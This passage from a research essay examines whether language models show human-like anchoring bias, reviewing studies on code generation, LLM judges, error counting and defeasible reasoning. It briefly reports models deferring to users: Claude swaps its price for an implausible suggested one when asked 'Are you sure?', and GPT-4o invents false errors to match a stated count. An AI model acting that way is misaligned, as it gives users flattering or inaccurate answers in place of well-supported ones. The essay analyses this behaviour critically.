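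They would also need to define "no difference", because it is the prediction in many cells of the table and a non-significant result does not establish it. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang set 0.10 in advance as the smallest change in the anchoring index that would matter. Researchers running the combined experiment could use the same figure and accept "no difference" only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

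### Mixed mechanisms and different models

A real result may not fit any single column. Harris and Speekenbrink note that several processes may produce anchoring in people, and the same could be true of a model. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks, trained on a simple kind of arithmetic, that contained several circuits for the same task. These circuits sometimes interfered with each other. A language model might, for example, copy the anchor in a tenth of its answers and treat it as information in the rest.

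Researchers can describe such a model as a weighted mixture of the accounts, but with six accounts and seven rows, some set of weights will come close to almost any pattern of results. One solution is to estimate the weights on half of the items and use them to predict the results for the other half. Another is to look at individual answers instead of averages, since exact repeats reveal copying even when they are rare.

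The mixture may also vary between models. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that anchoring depends on post-training, the training a base model receives after its initial training, such as instruction tuning. In Jhang's experiment, random anchors had a very large effect on Qwen3-8B and almost none on gpt-oss-120b. So a result for one model is weak evidence about another, and averaging over several models could produce a human-looking pattern that none of them shows.

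Comparing related models can also help identify the cause of a mechanism. Shah and colleagues recommend changing one feature at a time, such as the training data or architecture, to see which ones a human-like result depends on. For anchoring, researchers could run the combined experiment on a base model and its instruction-tuned version. If only the tuned version responds to the source of the number, instruction tuning has probably taught it to use anchors as information. If both repeat implausible anchors equally often, the copying probably comes from the original training on text.

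## When a human bias label is justified

A researcher who reports "anchoring bias" in a language model may be making up to four claims: that the model's answers shift toward a number in its prompt, that the shift is an error, that other findings about human anchoring will also hold for the model, and that the shift has the same cause as in people. Most studies test only the first claim and leave readers to assume the other three.

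### The evidence each claim needs

To show a shift toward a number, an experimenter needs matched prompts with a high and a low anchor, and a signed measure such as the original anchoring index.

An error is a departure from some standard, so the researcher has to name the standard. Accuracy can be a misleading standard when every anchor is wrong. Suppose a company's spam filter labels nine messages in ten correctly, and a model that checks the filter's work gives its labels some weight, which usually helps the model. If a researcher then supplies only wrong labels, the model's accuracy will fall even if it weighs them sensibly. The researcher therefore has to show that the model gives the anchor more weight than its source deserves. This is clearest when the prompt describes the anchor as a random number, which deserves no weight.

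Readers who know the human research will expect "anchoring" to mean more than a shift toward the anchor. People's anchoring can persist even when they know about it, so a company might conclude that warning its model is pointless. Each such expectation needs its own test, because a model that resembles people in several ways may still differ from them in another. Shaki and colleagues found no anchoring in GPT-3, but they did find four other human effects, including priming. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) reports that models' wrong answers often differed from the typical human ones.

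The claim about cause needs experiments that separate the human accounts from each other and from copying. It is also independent of the claim about error. A model that copies a random number makes an error without using any process from the human theories. Another model might use a human process well because the number was informative. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a model's strategy just because it differs from the human one, so an unfamiliar cause is not evidence of an error by itself.

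### Human biases as a way to find failures

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) used the idea of anchoring to look for mistakes in models that write code. They tested OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen on 164 programming problems. Each problem gives the name and inputs of a function (a small program that does one job), an English description of what it should do, and a few examples. Automatic tests check whether the model's code works.

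Before each problem, Jones and Steinhardt placed an *anchor function*, which could begin with lines from a correct solution but always ended with wrong ones. In one version, the wrong lines printed each input. In another, the wrong lines joined the inputs as text and returned the result. The prompt then gave the original problem, followed by any correct lines from the anchor function, and the model had to write the rest of the solution.

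Both models became less accurate. When the prompt included at least one correct line, 32% to 61% of Codex's solutions contained the loop from the printing version, and some of those solutions were correct. Codex sometimes copied only part of the anchor function. With the version that joined the inputs, it reproduced the entire function in 7% to 12% of cases but used its last line in 26% to 46%.

Jones and Steinhardt also adapted 14 of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions for GPT-3. Each prompt first gave a true limit, for example that the Mississippi is longer than 1,000 miles, and then asked for the length. The percentages they report correspond to 56 prompts, and GPT-3's estimate moved toward the stated number in 20 of them, moved away in 6 and stayed the same in 7. The other 23 answers were gibberish. The revised estimate exactly matched the stated number 67% of the time. An answer of 1,000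 miles contradicts the hint that the river is longer than that, so these matches look more like copying than a sensible use of the hint.

Jones and Steinhardt used human biases to guess how models might fail and to design prompts that would reveal those failures. They did not set out to show that models think like people. They call people a *reference system*, meaning a system similar enough to the one under study to suggest what to look for. They add that evolution or other complex systems could serve the same purpose.

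### Thorstad's defence of the models

David Thorstad argues in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that the case for many alleged model biases is weaker than it seems. He understands a bias as a violation of a genuine standard of reasoning. Many philosophers doubt that such standards apply to language models, so he counts something as a model's bias if it would be a bias in a person. This lets him reuse arguments that philosophers and psychologists have developed to defend human reasoning.

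One such argument is that the researchers chose the wrong standard. Lin and Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug interactions into five types, and 85.2% of the dataset was labelled "negative", meaning no interaction. They then replaced every medical term with "N/A" and expected an unbiased model to choose each type 20% of the time. After training on the full set, GPT-3 chose "negative" about 72% of the time, which Lin and Ng called availability bias. Thorstad replies that a good reasoner with no other information should rely on how common each type has been. By that standard, GPT-3 relied on its experience slightly too little.

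He makes three objections to the anchoring experiment on code. First, Jones and Steinhardt sometimes describe the models as adjusting their solutions, but they have no evidence about the process. Second, the anchor functions were relevant, since they resembled correct solutions and usually contained part of one. Using relevant information is not a bias unless it is given too much weight, and Jones and Steinhardt did not try to show that the models did this. Finally, even if the code had been irrelevant, the models had good reason to presume it was relevant, because few programmers in their training data were trying to mislead them.

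Thorstad does not expect this approach to explain away every alleged bias, but he suggests that the model results help defend people against the charge of bias. If very different systems show the same apparent bias, it is more likely to be a sensible response to the problem than a shared mistake. This argument is less convincing for language models, because they learned from human text and could have picked up human mistakes from it.

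### The best reply

Thorstad is right that the anchoring experiment does not show that the models gave the code too much weight. Codex's behaviour in another experiment by Jones and Steinhardt is harder to defend. Before each problem, they put an unrelated function with a single line of code in its body, such as one reporting that the function is unfinished. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 2.4%, and it repeated the line in 91.7% of its outputs.

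The unrelated function contained nothing useful, so the models' output can't be defended on the grounds that the anchor was relevant. It may still have been reasonable to presume relevance because, as Jones and Steinhardt note, an unfinished function in a real file may often precede another unfinished one. Codex may therefore have predicted well what such a file would contain, while failing to write the function that the prompt described. Thorstad's own test supports calling this an error, even if the habit behind it is sensible in general, because a human programmer who read the description and wrote "unfinished" would have failed at the task.

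The best reply, though, is to remove the reason for presuming that the number is relevant, as Jhang did by telling the models that the anchor was random. Qwen3-8B still followed it almost completely. Even if Qwen3-8B did so because it did not understand the description, that would be an error too. At least in this procedure, then, some models have an anchoring bias that Thorstad's objections do not rule out, and others, such as gpt-oss-120b, may not.

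### Earlier grades and stated error counts

Many companies use language models to grade text, and a grade from an earlier round can remain in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models to grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier scores at random from 0 to 3.99 but presented them as real.

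The extra information clearly lowered the average grade in seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but less than 0.1 for two of the others. If the pass mark were 4, the share of texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed would fall by 22 percentage points.

All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so the drop could be a pull toward a low number, or the models might have marked down any text that had already failed once. If the number itself matters, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the grade more than one of 3.9. On a creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the size of the earlier score made almost no difference to the probabilities of its grades. On a summarising task, its grade rose by 0.27 points for each extra point on the earlier score, which is comparable to an anchoring index of 0.27.

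Kapetanovic and colleagues then told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and revision details on the summarising task. Its grades no longer followed the earlier score, but they were still 0.46 points lower than grades given without the extra information. Before the instruction, they were 0.43 points lower. The instruction apparently removed the pull toward the earlier score and left a drop with some other cause. This result comes from a single text, so it may not hold for others.

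Whether the drop is an error depends on how the judge is used. A genuine earlier score is evidence about a text, and the models had no information showing that these scores were random, so taking them into account could be reasonable. But a company that wants an independent second opinion does not get one if the earlier score influences the judge, and GPT-4.1 did not fully follow the prompt's instruction to ignore the information.

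A second experiment fits Thorstad's view better. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 items into three categories. The items came from a system that checks messaging campaigns, and the prompt sometimes included a wrong earlier label. The wrong labels reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With a warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong labels. GPT-4.1 seems to have relied on the labels while there was reason to treat them as relevant, and largely stopped when told otherwise. Warnings often fail with people, so a prediction based on human behaviour would have been wrong here.

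The judge experiments therefore support the claim that a low earlier score lowers new grades in most of these models. They give only limited evidence that new grades move toward that score, and they do not test whether the cause is the same as in people.

The numbers had a much clearer influence in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026). Six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages, each with three to seven known errors. One prompt overstated the number of errors in the passage by exactly two, and another understated it by exactly two. The stated numbers were always four apart, so dividing the change in the reported count by four gives an anchoring index based on means.

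| Model | Average miscount with no number stated | Change in reported count | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2 too many | 3.74 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.3 too many | 3.29 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2 too many | 3.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 too many | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 too few | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8 too few | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The GPT and Claude models repeated the higher number exactly in 93% to 100% of their answers. But the models were told that the text had exactly that many errors and were asked to find them, so they may just have been following the instruction. Yang uses "anchoring" only to describe the behaviour, and says the experiment cannot separate it from imitating the number or following instructions.

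Some of the resulting answers were plainly wrong. GPT-4o found one of the four real errors in a passage. When the prompt said there were six, it kept that one and added five false ones, including four spaces that did not exist. However, the study did not compare the model with people, and a person whose teacher insisted on six errors might also count doubtful ones to reach that number.

An experimenter could test for deference by telling the model instead that a different passage had six errors. If the model's reported count stopped following the stated number, the original effect would have depended on the user's claim about the text. If the count still followed the number, copying or another form of anchoring would be more likely.

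### Anchoring without a number

Some researchers also use "anchoring" for tasks that don't involve estimating a quantity. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether nine models change a conclusion when new evidence defeats it. Each conversation begins with general rules about invented things, and new facts arrive one at a time. After each fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown to whether the conclusion follows. A formal procedure determines the correct answer.

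Sadhu and colleagues define the *anchoring rate* as the share of cases in which the correct answer changed but the model kept its first answer. On problems with rules that allow exceptions, the rate was 43% for GPT-5.1 and 48% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's rate fell to 3% when it reasoned before answering. They also compared the model's accuracy on facts that supported its current belief with its accuracy on facts that defeated it, and called the difference confirmation bias. GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5% of the time when a fact defeated its belief.

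This is good evidence of error, because the correct answers follow from rules in the prompt. The cause is much less clear. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but answered the main question correctly after only 20.3% of them. It may have taken "weakened" to mean less certain but still true, or it may have kept its answer consistent with the one before. For one Gemma 4 model, reversing the order of the two questions raised the difference in accuracy from about zero to 26 percentage points. Sadhu and colleagues did not test people on the task or investigate the cause.

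"The model keeps its first conclusion after contrary evidence" fully describes the result. Calling the result anchoring suggests that it is linked to numerical estimates, but the experiment does not test that link.

The link is weaker still in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Developers sometimes produce training material by giving a model a question and its answer and asking it to write reasoning that connects them. Another model then learns from this reasoning. Peng and colleagues call the influence of the visible answer "anchoring" and measure it in three ways: how much of the answer's distinctive wording appears in the reasoning, how much more predictable each token of the reasoning becomes when the answer is visible, and how well the reasoning predicts the answer. The table shows their scaled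 scores, where higher means more dependence on the answer.

| Instruction to the model | Shared wording | Predictability of each token | Prediction of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the shared wording but made each step depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this with people who find it harder to avoid thinking of a white bear after being told not to. An outline of the reasoning steps reduced all three scores.

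In this task, the model is supposed to use the answer, so the answer's influence is not an error. Any harm comes later, when the second model has to solve problems without seeing the answers. Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after it trained on ordinary reasoning of this kind, and to 44.2% after it trained on an improved version of the outlines. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the fall to a lack of similar mathematics in the training material. Their results support none of the four claims about anchoring, so "dependence on the visible answer" would be a more accurate name.

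### What the label helps with and what it hides

A human label can point researchers to failures they might otherwise miss. Jones and Steinhardt also borrowed the finding that people sometimes replace a hard question with an easier one, which led them to ask Codex for programs that delete only the files that use all of several named software packages. With one or two packages, 90% of the programs were correct. With three or more, at least 80% would have deleted files they should have kept, often because they checked for any one of the packages instead of all of them. People who run such code need to know about this failure, whatever causes it.

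The label can also lead researchers to the wrong remedy. If anchoring comes from stopping an adjustment too early, asking the model to think longer should help. In the judge study, asking GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion step by step increased the drop on the summarising task from 0.43 to 0.63 points. In *DERELAB*, by contrast, reasoning almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's failure to change its conclusion. The models and tasks differ, but a remedy for one kind of "anchoring" may not work for another.

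Human research may also draw attention away from the simpler remedy of deleting the number from the prompt, which developers can often do. Psychologists look for ways to reduce a number's influence after people have seen it because people cannot forget it on request. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend removing earlier grades where the workflow allows it, and Yang recommends leaving expected error counts out of evaluation prompts.

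A human bias label can hide an ordinary cause, such as deference to the user. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that the question "Are you sure?" often made Claude replace its own price with a suggested one, even when the suggestion was implausible. ChatGPT changed its recommendation more cautiously. The question contains no number, so a pull toward a number does not explain why it had such a large effect. Giving in to a user who seems doubtful is a better explanation, and it calls for a different remedy, which is to train the model to keep a well-supported answer unless the user offers a reason to change it.

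Labels can even suggest the wrong direction, as they did for four of the six biases that Kraishan tested.

### The case for a neutral description

Researchers could avoid these problems by writing "sensitivity to numbers in the prompt". This phrase does not imply that the model made an error or that its behaviour has a human cause. It also raises useful questions about which numbers matter, where they appear and who supplied them.

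The phrase "sensitive to numbers in the prompt" is too broad, because it describes a model that correctly adds 12 and 7 as well as one whose estimates move away from an anchor. "Shift toward an irrelevant number" is better when the number is irrelevant. A neutral phrase also makes it harder for readers to find the human experiments on anchoring, many of which are worth repeating with models.

*Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, by Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, uses a compromise phrase, bias "functionally resembling cognitive bias". The phrase leaves the cause open but still implies that the shift is a bias and that it resembles the human one. Both claims need evidence. "Anchoring effect" assumes less if the researcher uses it only for the shift.

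### A rule for choosing the wording

Researchers should claim no more than their experiment tested, and should name a simpler cause if they have found one. The table applies this rule to common kinds of evidence.

| What the researcher has shown | Wording this permits |
|---|---|
| Added text containing a number changes the answers, but the role of the number is unclear | "The added text changes the model's answers" |
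| Answers move toward both high and low numbers in otherwise identical prompts | "The model shows an anchoring effect on this task" |
| The number also gets more weight than a stated standard allows, for example when the prompt calls it random | "The model shows an anchoring bias", with the standard |
| The model and a matched human sample show the effect and respond alike to a further change, such as removing the comparative question | "The model's anchoring resembles people's in this respect" |
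| Experiments that intervene in the process support the same steps in the model and in people | "The model and people anchor through the same process", with the process named |
| Controls show that the model copies the number or defers to the user | "The model copies the number" or "the model defers to the user" |
| The task involves no number or estimate | A plain description, such as "the model keeps its first conclusion" |

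The rows do not build on one another. A model's anchoring can resemble people's without being an error, for instance if both make reasonable use of an informative number.

Under this rule, the judge study supports the claim that a low earlier score makes most of these models grade more harshly. The error-count study supports the claim that the GPT and Claude models report roughly the number of errors stated in the prompt. Jhang's result for Qwen3-8B supports the label "anchoring bias" because the model's answers followed high and low numbers described in the prompt as random.
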